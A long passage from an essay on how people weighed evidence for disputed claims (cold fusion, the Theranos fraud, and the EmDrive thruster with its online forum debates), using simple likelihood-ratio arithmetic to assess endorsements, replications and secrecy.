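In *Undead Science* (2002), the sociologist Bart Simon argued that cold fusion had died for mainstream scientists but lived on in a parallel community. According to Mosher's review of the book, Simon had worked in a laboratory and talked to many scientists, some of whom he quotes anonymously. Britz's review summarises those who stayed as researchers diverting money from other grants, retired scientists working at home, and amateurs.

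### A community under siege

Goodstein didn't believe in cold fusion, but he understood why his friend Scaramuzzi stayed. Scaramuzzi worked for the Italian energy agency, which had gone four months without funding when he found neutrons. Within days of his press conference, parliament approved the agency's money, and the agency gave him a promotion it had long denied him because he wouldn't join a political party. His salary went from meagre to generous. He and the agency now both had a strong identity commitment to cold fusion.

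He also had his own data. Visiting experts blamed his neutron readings on humidity, temperature and power surges, and one of his young colleagues, Antonella De Ninno, asked Goodstein angrily, "Do they think we're stupid?" The group then bought one of the best neutron detectors in the world and set it up in a laboratory under a mountain, where the rock blocks cosmic rays. They still saw bursts of neutrons occasionally, but could not produce them on demand.

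A community in this position has trouble correcting itself. Cold fusion researchers saw themselves as "a community under siege", Goodstein wrote, so they accepted each other's experiments and theories at face value for fear of giving critics more ammunition. This let cranks thrive, which further hurt the serious researchers' reputations. In Rome in December 1993, when Scaramuzzi had to report results that undermined his own, his harshest comment was that they "have not been consolidated".

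Outsiders had stopped criticising as well. Simon thought the group had organised much of its identity and research around answering the objections of 1989 and 1990, partly because few came later. In 2003 the chemist Melvin Miles complained in a letter to a chemistry magazine that nobody would even attack the new work, and his letter got no replies. Goodstein wrote that "there is nobody out there listening." He did not believe in cold fusion, but he found Scaramuzzi's data impressive and wanted skilled rivals to try to prove it wrong.

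Holding a middle position on cold fusion was hard even for a Nobel laureate. Julian Schwinger treated it as a working hypothesis and looked for a mechanism that could explain it. When he submitted a paper in August 1989, the reviewers rejected it with what he called contempt, and he resigned from the American Physical Society. People with intermediate opinions had good reason to keep quiet or pick a side, which would make opinion look more divided than it was.

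Some people joined late, including Robert Duncan, a physicist who had assumed that others debunked cold fusion long ago. In 2009 the television programme *60 Minutes* sent him to inspect an Israeli laboratory for two days, and the visit convinced him that the heat was real. He started a research institute for the subject at the University of Missouri with $5.5 million in donations, and later worked on cold fusion in Texas. His change of mind was a real update, though he made it after studying a laboratory that a television producer had picked because it claimed success.

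### Controls, helium and ordinary water

The press release of March 1989 said the discovery would be "relatively easy" to turn into a source of heat and power. Supporters have changed the claim many times since. Under Lakatos's test, a good change predicts something new, and at least some of its predictions come true.

The answers to Lewis's objections look good at first. By 1993 researchers were stirring their cells or averaging the temperature across them. Sceptics had suggested that the cells stored chemical energy for weeks and then released it in a burst, but researchers now reported experiments in which far too little energy went in during the quiet periods to explain the bursts. Pons and Fleischmann had also failed to run a control with ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium and should therefore produce no excess heat. Scaramuzzi's group and several others ran this control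 and found excess heat only with heavy water.

Miles reported that his heavy-water cells produced helium roughly in proportion to their heat, as they should if deuterium nuclei were fusing into helium, and that cells with ordinary water produced neither. This was a risky prediction, and it is the closest the field came to a progressive step. But each helium atom formed this way would release about 23.8 million electronvolts, so a watt of heat for a day would make only as much helium as 160 millilitres of ordinary air contains. Two chemists who claimed in the 1920s to have made helium in palladium withdrew the claim after realising that their helium came from the air. Miles's result needed checking by people who doubted it, but Labinger and Weininger wrote in 2005 that work of this period had received little scrutiny of any kind.

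Meanwhile other groups were reporting heat from ordinary water. In 1989 that would have been a sign of a faulty heat measurement. The field never settled which result was wrong, and the claim eventually expanded to include both. *Measurement of radiant spectrum for excess heat generation in NiCu and Ni* (2025) reports heat from thin films of nickel and copper in either ordinary hydrogen or deuterium, and its introduction raises the possibility of a process "fundamentally different from conventional nuclear reactions". Nickel might behave differently from palladium. But if a cold control cell counts as evidence of deuterium fusion, and a warm one counts as evidence of some other new reaction, no control result can count against the claim any longer.

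### The 0.85 threshold

Some laboratories got excess heat from a few cells and none from the rest. In a book excerpted by New Energy Times, Charles Beaudette, who defends the field, writes that these researchers concluded the failed cells lacked some factor they weren't controlling. Without knowing the factor, they couldn't predict which cells would produce heat. In December 1993, American and Japanese groups at Maui proposed one, the ratio of deuterium to palladium atoms. They reported that cells never produced excess heat when the ratio was below 0.85 and essentially always did when it was above.

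By Lakatos's standard this was an excellent move, because it exposed the claim to quick refutation. If "essentially always" means 95% of the time, and we still assume that 5% of laboratories mistakenly see success, a well-loaded cell that stays cold has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. That result would lower someone's confidence from 20% to 1.3%, whereas an ordinary failed replication lowered it only to 7%.

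The prediction did not hold up. Reaching 0.85 is hard, but if it were enough to guarantee heat, a dependable demonstration should have followed within a few years. Instead the claim became weaker, and by 2009 Pownall was describing 0.85 as the minimum that cold fusion needs. Any failure below 0.85 could then be excused, while a cell at 0.9 may still stay cold. In *Cold fusion and reproducibility* (2010), a letter to *Physics Today*, the physicist Scott Chubb said the reasons for the early difficulties had "become well understood". Eleven years later the US energy research agency ARPA-E, while considering whether to fund the field, said it still had no "widely accepted, on-demand, repeatable" experiment.

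### New names

By 1993 the Japanese trade ministry was calling its programme "New Hydrogen Energy". Later names for cold fusion included "anomalous power", "low-energy nuclear reactions" (LENR) and, from 2002, "condensed matter nuclear science". In 2010 New Energy Times, a newsletter for the field, told researchers that saying "cold fusion" lost them respect among outsiders, and advised them to leave out their speculations about mechanism.

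ARPA-E had an honest reason for choosing the name "low-energy nuclear reactions". *Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025) explains that the agency wanted to take no position on what caused the reported effects.

But each new name also commits its users to less. Calling the process deuterium "fusion" implies neutrons, tritium or helium in known proportions, so physicists could look for them and find too few. The philosopher William McKinney thought the decisive blow to cold fusion came when physicists showed that the gamma rays Pons and Fleischmann reported were spurious. Labinger and Weininger point out that cold fusion researchers were committed to no theory, so losing the gamma rays gave them no reason to doubt the heat. A new name can't be progressive or degenerating in itself, but dropping the theory left researchers with few claims that could be proved wrong.

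### The E-Cat

In January 2011 Andrea Rossi, an Italian entrepreneur, demonstrated a device called the E-Cat in Bologna. He said it produced kilowatts of heat from nickel powder, ordinary hydrogen and a secret catalyst, and he promised to sell it. An American company, Industrial Heat, paid him more than $10 million but refused to pay a further $89 million after a year-long test of a larger plant. Rossi sued, and they settled in 2017. Nobody has independently confirmed that an E-Cat works.

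Rossi's secrecy served as an auxiliary hypothesis that could explain away almost any doubt, because no outsider could examine the catalyst. When Price cited Rossi's results in a 2015 essay, the biologist Jerry Coyne objected on his blog that Rossi had let nobody take the device apart (Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015)).

Many cold fusion researchers distrusted Rossi, and they can fairly say that one man's device, the E-Cat, proves nothing about palladium cells. But a working E-Cat would have counted as a triumph for the whole field. Price treated Rossi's results as encouraging in 2015, yet he and his co-authors leave the E-Cat out of their 2026 history. Omitting failed predictions like this one makes the field look more progressive than it was.

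### Whether scientists shut the field out too fast

Messinger and colleagues make a serious case that they did. They argue that hardly any of the 1989 experiments were true replications, because nobody outside Utah had the full procedure. They cite the physicist Peter Hagelstein, who recalls that Pons and Fleischmann reported heat from only 10% to 20% of their electrodes, whereas a well-known failed attempt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested one. The arithmetic supports them. If a real effect shows up in 15% of electrodes, a laboratory has to test 19 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single electrode that produces no heat has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.95, or 0.89, which is almost no evidence.

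They also say the government panel, which found no convincing evidence that cold fusion was real, should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that it wasn't. A possible source of cheap clean energy, they argue, deserves attention on weaker evidence. And they blame the journal *Nature* for making the verdict hard to reopen. On the first anniversary of the press conference, David Lindley, one of the journal's editors, asked whether "a measure of unrestrained mockery" would have finished cold fusion off sooner.

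The second government review, in 2004, gives them some support. Eighteen reviewers read a survey of the evidence written by the field's advocates. Two-thirds were unconvinced, but a third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring, and nearly all agreed that agencies should consider funding well-designed proposals. This was a much more favorable response than the field's public reputation would suggest.

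The stigma kept useful critics away, but it doesn't explain why the supporters failed to establish the effect among themselves. Goodstein reported in 1994 that Japan's trade ministry had committed $30 million over four years, on top of Toyota's support for Pons and Fleischmann. The ministry ended its programme in 1997 without confirming the original claim, and Toyota closed its laboratory in Nice in 1998.

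The missing recipe is also a weaker excuse after 1996. Michael McKubre, one of the field's leading experimenters, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one group that had ever tried to copy the Pons–Fleischmann experiment exactly. That group, a French team of engineers led by Lonchampt, reported excess heat of up to 150% at boiling point. Messinger and colleagues consider the lack of other attempts a fair criticism of the field. The field deserves stronger criticism, because every laboratory in the community should have tried to copy a published recipe for 150% excess heat before trying anything else. McKubre later wrote that "The barbarians are not outside the gates", and blamed much of the secrecy on the pursuit of glory and wealth by people in the field, himself included.

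### Tabletop power or a small nuclear effect

In 2015 Google began paying about 30 researchers on some 12 projects to re-examine cold fusion. The work stayed confidential until the researchers published in *Nature* in 2019. Google recruited the venture capitalist Matt Trevithick to lead the programme, and Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia was the paper's lead author. The researchers tried palladium loaded with deuterium, pulses of deuterium ions fired at palladium, and metal powders heated in hydrogen, which resembled Rossi's method. They found no excess heat in 420 tests of the powders and no sign of cold fusion in the other work. They did not rule the effect out, because they had great difficulty loading palladium with as much deuterium as supporters say it needs.

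These results are strong evidence against heated powders as a source of power, and weaker evidence about highly loaded palladium. Messinger and colleagues discount them further, saying that Google's teams, like those of 1989, lacked the full original procedures. That might be true, but Google's teams had money and time that the 1989 laboratories lacked. Supporters who accept this excuse should say in advance what would count as a fair test.

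The negative result helped the field raise money. In 2020 the European Union began funding two projects with nearly €10 million in total, and the public description of one mentioned Google's interest. Messinger and colleagues think Google's work also influenced ARPA-E, which announced about $10 million for eight projects in 2023. This was the Department of Energy's first money for cold fusion in 30 years, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold*, whose author belongs to one of the funded teams. In Japan the company Clean Planet has been developing boilers with a large manufacturer since 2021, but has not released a working reactor. The funding shows that the stigma has weakened, but it is poor evidence that the effect exists, because funders can reasonably back a long shot.

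ARPA-E improved the test by asking its teams to prioritise detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over measuring heat, because small errors can mimic excess heat and nuclear reactions should leave nuclear traces. It also wanted one "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could repeat. Messinger and colleagues cite an early report from 2025 as a sign that the programme has improved radiation measurements, but in January 2026 they could still only suggest experiments that might serve as the reference.

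Success on those terms would also be much less than Pons and Fleischmann announced. Ordinary deuterium fusion that released 1,000 neutrons a second would be easy to detect with good equipment, but it would produce only about a billionth of a watt.

Berlinguette's group published a result of about that size in *Nature* in August 2025. Their benchtop reactor fires deuterium ions into a palladium target fast enough to cause some ordinary fusion. On the other side of the target, an electrochemical cell much like the one from 1989 pushes in more deuterium for the ions to hit. The cell raised the fusion rate by about 15%, which the group confirmed by counting neutrons. The reactor used about 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt from fusion. The experiment shows that loading a metal with deuterium can modestly change the rate of a known nuclear reaction, the kind of effect Teller wanted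 to investigate in 1989. It doesn't test whether a cell without the ion beam produces any fusion, let alone enough to heat water.

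## Theranos: belief when the evidence was withheld

Anyone with palladium, heavy water and enough time could build a cold fusion cell and test it, but nobody outside Theranos could test its blood analyser, the Edison. The company sold test results instead of machines, published almost nothing about their accuracy and lied to many of the people who asked. Its supporters had to rely on other people's accounts, most of which originated with Elizabeth Holmes.

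### From a $9 billion valuation to prison

The fullest official account is Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's amended opinion in *United States v. Holmes* (2025), a federal appeals court ruling that upheld the convictions. Elizabeth Holmes started Theranos in 2003. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and became its president. Their staff developed 300 tests for small blood samples but ran only twelve on the company's own device, the Edison. The laboratory ran the rest of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

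In autumn 2013 Theranos began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies, and over the next year it sold shares to wealthy investors. Its valuation peaked at $9 billion, according to The Daily Beast's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea* (2026).

The first published doubts came early in 2015 from John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of medical research. In *Stealth research*, Ioannidis (2015) listed seven news outlets that had covered Theranos, then searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found two articles by Theranos employees, neither of them relevant. Some months later the Toronto biochemist Eleftherios Diamandis disputed the company's claims about speed, cost, pain and the delivery of results (BioSpace, *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research*). On 21 September Dark Daily (2015), a news site for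 laboratory managers, reported that Mario Plebani, who ran a hospital laboratory in Padua, had taken up the same concerns in an editorial.

In mid-October John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos used its own device for only a small fraction of its tests. Federal inspectors made an unannounced visit that autumn and concluded that the laboratory's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy". In the spring of 2016 Theranos voided every patient result from the Edison. In July the regulator revoked the licence of Theranos's California laboratory and banned Holmes for two years from owning or running a laboratory. The company dissolved in September 2018, three months after prosecutors charged Holmes and Balwani.

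In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three who had bought shares in 2014. It acquitted her on the charges involving patients and could not agree on the charges involving three people who had invested in 2013. A second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts that July. CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* reports that the judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months and Balwani to 155.

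Most of their appeals have failed. In February 2025 the appeals court upheld the convictions and an order to repay victims $452 million, and that December it refused a rehearing. There are 14 victims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes' Fraud Conviction Upheld by Ninth Circuit* (2025). In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Holmes has done slightly better. Her sentence now stands at 10 years and 3 months, according to *You Can See Everything Elizabeth Holmes Said Under Oath* by the legal journalist Anna Bower (2026). She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027. In 2025 she asked President Trump to commute her sentence, and the request was still pending in late September 2026.

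### How endorsements become evidence

Suppose an investor gives a company like Theranos a 5% chance of having what it claims. A respected person who checks carefully might endorse 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so each endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 5. One endorsement raises the investor's confidence to 21%. Five raise it to 99.4% if the endorsers checked independently.

Now the investor learns that none of the five checked anything. They would have backed the company whether or not its machine worked, so their endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and confidence falls back to 5%, even though the investor has learned nothing new about blood testing. A single disclosure about Theranos could cancel years of evidence in its favour at once, whereas a failed replication of cold fusion added a little evidence against the claim, and believers could argue about how much.

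The endorsements of Theranos were far from independent. The seven news outlets drew heavily on the same interviews with Holmes, and some endorsements had never been given. Holmes admitted that she had put the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on reports praising the technology, which she described to Walgreens as the drug companies' own validation. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive, a website that collects and summarises the trial transcripts, covers the admission in *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct (Continued)*. Pfizer's own scientist Shane Weber had reviewed Theranos in 2008 and decided that the system was not ready for clinical use, according to the archive's *Shane Weber — Direct/Cross/Redirect*.

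Theranos staff put important guests in a room with a device that appeared to be testing their blood. The device was running a "null protocol", which did no test, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other companies' machines. A demonstration that appears to succeed whether or not the device works also has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gave visitors no evidence about the technology.

Secrecy protected all this because a lack of publications is only weak evidence that a product doesn't work. In 2019 Ioannidis and two colleagues looked at 47 health companies that were or had been worth over $1 billion. Together they had published 425 papers, about nine each, and The Stanford Daily (2019) reports that few of the papers were much cited. If 80% of companies with a working product publish nothing useful, compared with 95% of those without one, then publishing nothing useful has a likelihood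 ratio of 0.84 for a working product. That is about as weak as the evidence from a failed replication when the recipe is finicky. Investors made a similar point against the study. Nina Kjellson, of the venture firm Canaan Partners, argued that publications were only a small part of the checking that goes on in private research.

Ioannidis said that secret research left nobody able to tell which evidence to trust, but he had not said that the Edison didn't work. Outsiders have the same problem with unpublished results at AI companies. Theranos's lawyers urged him to recant or soften his criticism, arguing that the company was winning approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By October 2015, the FDA had cleared just one Theranos test, for a herpes virus.

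### Fraud and honest error

People who make an honest mistake have no reason to hide the signs of it. Cold fusion researchers, for example, openly reported the cells that produced no excess heat. Theranos, however, managed what outsiders saw, and the former employee Daniel Edlin testified about concealed errors in demonstrations (the archive's *Daniel Edlin — Direct/Cross (Continued)*). A lack of reported failures is much less reassuring when the people who benefit from it decide what gets reported.

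Holmes opened her testimony by describing her faith in the technology (the archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes — Direct*), and she may have been telling the truth. But a founder can sincerely expect a machine to work in two years and still commit fraud by lying about whether it works today. The jury had to decide only whether she had set out to deceive investors about things like revenue, military contracts and whose machines did the testing.

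### Investors

People who bought shares in 2013 and 2014 saw a lot of apparent evidence. Holmes and Balwani told Brian Grossman, who ran a health-care hedge fund, that Theranos had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. They gave Lisa Peterson, who managed money for the billionaire DeVos family, papers projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. According to Nguyen, Theranos actually had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and declared under $2 million of income for 2015. In November 2013, Balwani told Holmes that they had $15 million left and were spending up to $2 million a week, enough for about two months.

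The DeVos family invested about $100 million, and Grossman's fund, which invested nearly as much, sued Theranos in October 2016 and settled the next year. Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the *Journal*, invested $125 million. Holmes asked him to stop Carreyrou's story, and he refused. He later sold his shares back to Theranos for a dollar to claim the tax loss, a clear sign that he had given up on the company. In 2017 most of the late investors accepted extra shares in return for promising not to sue. They may have thought the company could still recover, or they may just have preferred extra shares to a lawsuit that would win them nothing.

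Business partners had better evidence but were slow to act on it. The archive's *Steven Burd — Direct* shows that Burd, who ran the supermarket chain Safeway, relied on Holmes's word through repeated delays in delivering devices. Walgreens cut back its planned expansion partly because so many customers were having blood drawn from a vein in the usual way. Holmes and Balwani kept telling investors that the Walgreens partnership was growing.

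The investor Tim Draper defended Holmes longest and most publicly. He backed her at the start, around 2004, and his daughter was her childhood friend. In 2018, after the Securities and Exchange Commission charged Holmes with fraud, he was still praising her on television and blaming the journalist who investigated her. After the verdict, he said he feared for entrepreneurship in America.

Draper's early stake was small beside the later ones, so money alone is a poor explanation for his continued belief. He had more to lose as a family friend and as a man known for spotting founders. More charitably, he had invested in a teenager and an idea before anyone made the false statements in the indictment, and no disclosure about the Edison proves that the idea was bad. But blaming the press is an auxiliary hypothesis that can be tested. If hostile reporting had killed a working device, someone should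 have found it worthwhile to revive it after a lender took over the patents in 2018, but nobody has.

### The board

In 2013 the directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and James Mattis, a Marine general who had just retired. Mattis had met Holmes while he commanded US forces in the Middle East, and he wanted to compare the Edison with the military's existing tests before using it on casualties. The comparison was never finished. The archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts* says that he then joined the board and invested about $85,000, when Holmes was his only source of information. He agreed under cross-examination that he had no expertise in laboratory science and depended on others to judge the technology.

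Holmes had reassured the general whose name gave investors confidence. He testified that he didn't recall hearing that Theranos ran most tests on other companies' equipment, and that the twelve-test limit would have mattered to him.

He learned from the *Journal*'s report about both the equipment and the number of blood draws from veins. He saw a problem of integrity and transparency, and agreed that the company urgently needed a blind test of its accuracy, but he went on supporting Theranos. He was unsure exactly when he lost confidence, but it was by about mid-2016, after further surprises. He told the court, "I didn't know what to believe about Theranos anymore". Eight months is slow for someone who had learned that the claims he relied on were wrong, though a director also has duties to a company in trouble, as well as fees, stock options and a reputation to protect. For much of that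 time he seems to have thought that the report showed a lack of openness but did not settle whether the machine was accurate.

Shultz had better evidence and rejected it. His grandson Tyler worked at Theranos, saw quality-control failures, complained to Holmes and resigned in April 2014. Tyler told his grandfather, who believed Holmes. Shultz was weighing a young relative's firsthand account against the word of a founder he admired and a board full of friends who all seemed to agree with her. He took years to say publicly that he was proud of what Tyler had done.

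### Employees

Erika Cheung joined the company in October 2013, her first job after university, and worked in its clinical laboratory. The archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts* describes what she saw. The Edison handled one type of test for one patient at a time, and it kept failing quality control, in which staff check the machine by running a sample with a known answer. Staff often deleted two of the six data points behind a result, with no rule for which ones to drop. Cheung warned her managers and refused to run a patient's hepatitis C sample on the Edison. Balwani questioned her qualifications and told her to process samples without asking questions, and she left about six months after she started. In September 2015 she reported the laboratory to the federal regulator.

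The defence pointed out that she mostly ran experiments for others to analyse, and that a failed quality check stopped patient results from going out. Both points are fair, but they matter less because other employees also testified that they had warned Holmes and Balwani, who dismissed the warnings or blamed something other than the device. Courthouse News (2025) reports that Kingshuk Das, who later took over the laboratory, called the Edison "unsuitable for clinical use".

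Cheung had a salary to lose, and she had reason to fear the company's lawyers once it suspected her of talking to a reporter. But she could see the data and had no reputation resting on Theranos, so her case fits the simple arithmetic well. Prosecutors, however, picked witnesses who had seen problems or been deceived, so we learn little from the trials about what the hundreds of other employees believed. Many of them had no access to the laboratory. Carreyrou later wrote that after the *Journal*'s report, staff at a company meeting chanted an obscenity at him. Balwani was in the room, so the chant is weak evidence that they believed in the company. It is weaker evidence than the siege mentality of cold fusion researchers, who had their own experiments to defend.

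### Admirers in the press and online

Roger Parloff did as much as any journalist to make Holmes famous, with a cover story in *Fortune* in June 2014. In December 2015, two months after the *Journal*'s report, he published an article on how Theranos had misled him about its tests. He later testified for the prosecution. His professional reputation depended on the story, and a reporter in that position protects his reputation better by correcting the error than by defending it, an incentive few investors had.

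*Forbes* took until June 2016 to cut its estimate of Holmes's fortune from $4.5 billion to nothing. *Glamour* honoured her as one of its women of the year in November 2015, weeks after the exposé, though it had presumably chosen her beforehand.

The statisticians' blog Simply Statistics had already been sceptical. Its post of 23 May 2016, *Update on Theranos*, repeats the *Journal*'s account of a doctor who sent a patient to the emergency room because of abnormal results that Theranos later corrected to normal. The post states that "research done in secret is not research at all". The blog's readers and writers knew what missing data meant, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary admirers reacted. Those admirers had little at stake, and most could drop Theranos without telling anyone.

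Recent posts on Elizabeth Holmes's X account are no guide to what she believes. They have been abrasive and friendly to Trump, which surprised people who remembered her public manner. After seeing Nathan Fielder and Lance Oppenheim's documentary *You Can See Everything*, Novak (2026) explained in *Elizabeth Holmes's Social Media Feed Hits Different* that Holmes's husband, Billy Evans, has run the account since she went to prison in 2023.

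### Charisma, fear of missing out and a famous board

Holmes's charisma, the most popular explanation for why people believed in Theranos, seems to have mattered most to those who had no other evidence. It fits Burd, Mattis and George Shultz, who all dealt with her directly and trusted her. It fails for people who had met her and also had data, such as Weber, who turned Theranos down in 2008, and Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who resigned. Observers also attribute charisma after the fact. If the Edison had worked, articles would now describe Holmes's stare and black turtleneck as signs of a visionary.

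Peterson's testimony is direct evidence of fear of missing out. She told the court that her team was careful not to press Holmes too hard, because investors who did might not get another invitation. Still, asking harder questions would not have been enough. Grossman's fund, which specialised in health care, asked detailed questions and got false answers. The investors who testified also had reason to present themselves as victims who had checked Theranos's claims, while the defence wanted them to look like gamblers who hadn't bothered.

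The famous board doesn't explain why Draper and the other early backers invested, since Shultz joined only in 2011. It does help explain the large investments of 2014. Daniel Mosley, one of the three investors Holmes was convicted of defrauding, was Kissinger's lawyer. He looked into Theranos at Kissinger's request, invested about $6 million, and introduced several rich families to the company, including the DeVoses. Each of them could reasonably assume that someone before them had checked the company.

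A simple check was available the whole time. Google's venture fund considered investing and sent an employee to Walgreens for a test, where staff wanted to draw blood from a vein instead of pricking a finger. The fund passed. Its chief executive told this story in October 2015, days after the *Journal*'s report, when it was easy to tell. Investors who decided against Theranos for bad reasons have had no cause to bring it up.

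The same bias affects everything witnesses said in 2021 about what they had thought in 2013. Secrecy, delays, an overconfident founder and a board of eminent non-specialists look like obvious warnings now. But plenty of companies with real products share some of these signs, and nobody has counted how many, so an investor can't use them to estimate how likely the next secretive company is to be a fraud. Checking a claim at its source, which in this case meant ringing Pfizer, is a better defence because it works without knowing how common fraud is.

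## EmDrive and LK-99: what archived online discussions show

The EmDrive and LK-99 were far more open to outside testing than Theranos's technology. A determined amateur could build a microwave cavity in a garage, and a well-equipped chemistry laboratory could make a batch of LK-99 in a few days. Theranos kept its data private, which left its admirers little evidence to debate. People argued about the EmDrive and LK-99 results on forums and under videos, and much of what they wrote is still online and dated, so readers can check who said what before each result came in.

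### A thrust that came from heat

The EmDrive is a closed copper cavity shaped like a bucket, wider at one end than the other. Microwaves inside it push very slightly on the walls that reflect them. Roger Shawyer's company, SPR Ltd, explains the thrust as an imbalance in these pushes, which the cavity amplifies. But the waves also push on the sloping side wall, and all the pushes on a closed box add up to zero. For the same reason, a driver can't move a car by pushing on the windscreen from inside.

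A beam of light pushes back on its source with 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt. In 2012 SPR Ltd publicised a Chinese measurement of 720 millinewtons of EmDrive thrust from 2.5 kilowatts, more than 80,000 times as much per kilowatt. White and colleagues tested a cavity at NASA's Eagleworks laboratory and measured 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, which is 360 times the push of light but only 1/240 of the Chinese figure. An effect that shrinks as the measurements get better is often a measurement error.

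White and colleagues mounted the cavity on one arm of a balance in a vacuum chamber, fed it 40 to 80 watts and measured how far the arm moved. With no air to carry heat away, a heat sink expanded, which shifted the balance and moved the arm in the same direction as the supposed thrust. They acknowledged that the heat moved the arm slightly more than the thrust did. To separate the two, they fitted a straight line to the later part of the run, extended it back to the moment they switched on the microwaves, and counted the gap between the line and the arm's starting position as thrust. In one 60-watt run, they calculated a thrust of 106 micronewtons. This method works if heat moves the arm at a steady rate. If the arm moves fast at first and then slows down, the method finds a gap even when there is no thrust.

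The team had also worked hard to find the microwave settings that gave the most thrust. If the thrust was an error, that search would have picked out the settings with the largest error. In *Close Look at Recent EmDrive Paper* (2017), on the interstellar travel blog Centauri Dreams, George Hathaway listed missing control tests. For example, the team had not run the cavity pointing straight up or down, where a real thrust could not have swung the arm.

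Martin Tajmar's group in Dresden needed several attempts to find the cause. In 2018 they cut the power reaching the cavity to almost nothing, and the balance still registered a thrust, according to National Geographic (2018). They suspected that the Earth's magnetic field was pushing on the power cables. Marc Millis, who once ran NASA's research on speculative propulsion, thought it too early for firm conclusions. He noted in Centauri Dreams' *Marc Millis on Mach Effect Thruster, EmDrive Tests* (2018) that only 2 of the usual 60 watts had reached the cavity. He was right to wait, because the magnetic explanation turned out to be incomplete. According to New Atlas, the group then redesigned the experiment to remove such interference and to address other teams' suggestions.

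By 2021, researchers had reproduced a thrust like NASA's and then made it vanish by changing how they hung the cavity. *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* explains that the engine had been warming up and warping its mounting, which created the false thrust. Because they could switch the effect on and off, they had probably found its cause, whereas a laboratory that only finds no thrust may have made a mistake. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* reports that any remaining thrust is weaker than the push of light at the same power, so a beam of light would propel a spacecraft at least as well.

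### What people wrote on the forums

Enthusiasts followed the NASA work on NASASpaceflight, an independent forum, where the Eagleworks engineer Paul March posted updates. In late 2015 he described a new damper that cut stray magnetic fields at least tenfold, and wiring changes to reduce other electrical forces. *NASA Engineer Provides Update on Impossible EM Drive*, from In Compliance, quotes his last line, "And yet the anomalous thrust signals remain". *New EMDrive goes through another round of tests* has a longer copy of the post, in which March adds that he couldn't show the supporting data until the laboratory's next paper came out.

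Readers therefore had no data, only a credible insider's list of errors he had dealt with. Suppose a reader gives the EmDrive a 5% chance of being real and spreads the other 95% evenly over ten possible errors. Ruling out five of them raises the chance that it is real to only about 10%. The reader should also leave room for errors that nobody has listed. March's improvements dealt with magnetism and wiring, but the most important error was heat.

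Physics Forums, whose moderators are volunteers, had banned discussion of the EmDrive. In a 2015 thread, *Can NASA's Impossible EM Drive Revolutionize Space Travel?*, someone replied that the site did not allow it "even to debunk". A year later, in *Is the EmDrive still considered a verboten topic in space exploration?*, the user tionis asked whether the ban still held now that a paper had passed peer review. A moderator said that the volunteers could not keep the discussion useful without solid results, but that they would read the paper and reconsider. They read it and kept the ban. They doubted that the data showed any effect, and thought the EmDrive was far more likely to be "cold fusion all over again".

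The moderators had promised only to consider a peer-reviewed paper, and they gave reasons that anyone could check for rejecting it, though asking for one and then rejecting it looks a little like changing the standard. As an example of surprising evidence handled well, they pointed to the OPERA collaboration. When it measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, its members said they must have made a mistake and asked other physicists to help find it. When nomadreid raised the EmDrive again in 2020, in *NASA connection to EM drive research*, the moderators closed the thread until new peer-reviewed work appeared.

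Elsewhere, people gave up on the EmDrive but not on exotic propulsion. On an electronics forum in 2018, cmartinez read about the early Dresden result and seemed to accept that the EmDrive was nearly finished. In the same post, cmartinez welcomed news of another propellantless device, the Mach-effect thruster, which Tajmar's group was also testing. In 2021, members of a forum for fans of an unconventional fusion reactor discussed *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust*. One praised Tajmar, and another thought apart from Shawyer "pretty much everyone else has given up".

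In an earlier thread on the same forum, *EM Drive*, members challenged each other's reasoning. A team with a similar thruster had clarified that its device was not an EmDrive, and one member accused it of moving the goalposts. Another replied that the clarification made sense if "EmDrive" meant Shawyer's own device. Both had a point, because the narrower name was accurate but also meant that the failure of Shawyer's cavity no longer counted against the other thruster.

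The change is clearest on Reddit, where r/EmDrive invites builders, believers and sceptics to discuss the device politely. Its welcome text now describes the EmDrive as "sadly" a "pseudoscientific fraud". The text puts the invention nearly 20 years in the past, which would date the wording to about 2020, and it does not mention the decisive Dresden test, so whoever wrote it had probably given up on the device before the best evidence came in. "Fraud" is the wrong word, because White's team published its thermal problem and its method for anyone to criticise. A few moderators can rewrite a welcome text, so it doesn't show what the members came to believe.

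In the later posts, one person advertises a new drive of his own. Another had built a home laboratory and detected about 18 millinewtons of thrust from a kilowatt, 15 times NASA's figure, but acknowledged that this could have been a false positive. He stopped because a vacuum chamber and magnetic shielding cost too much, and later released 39 videos in the hope of inspiring someone else "despite naysayers".

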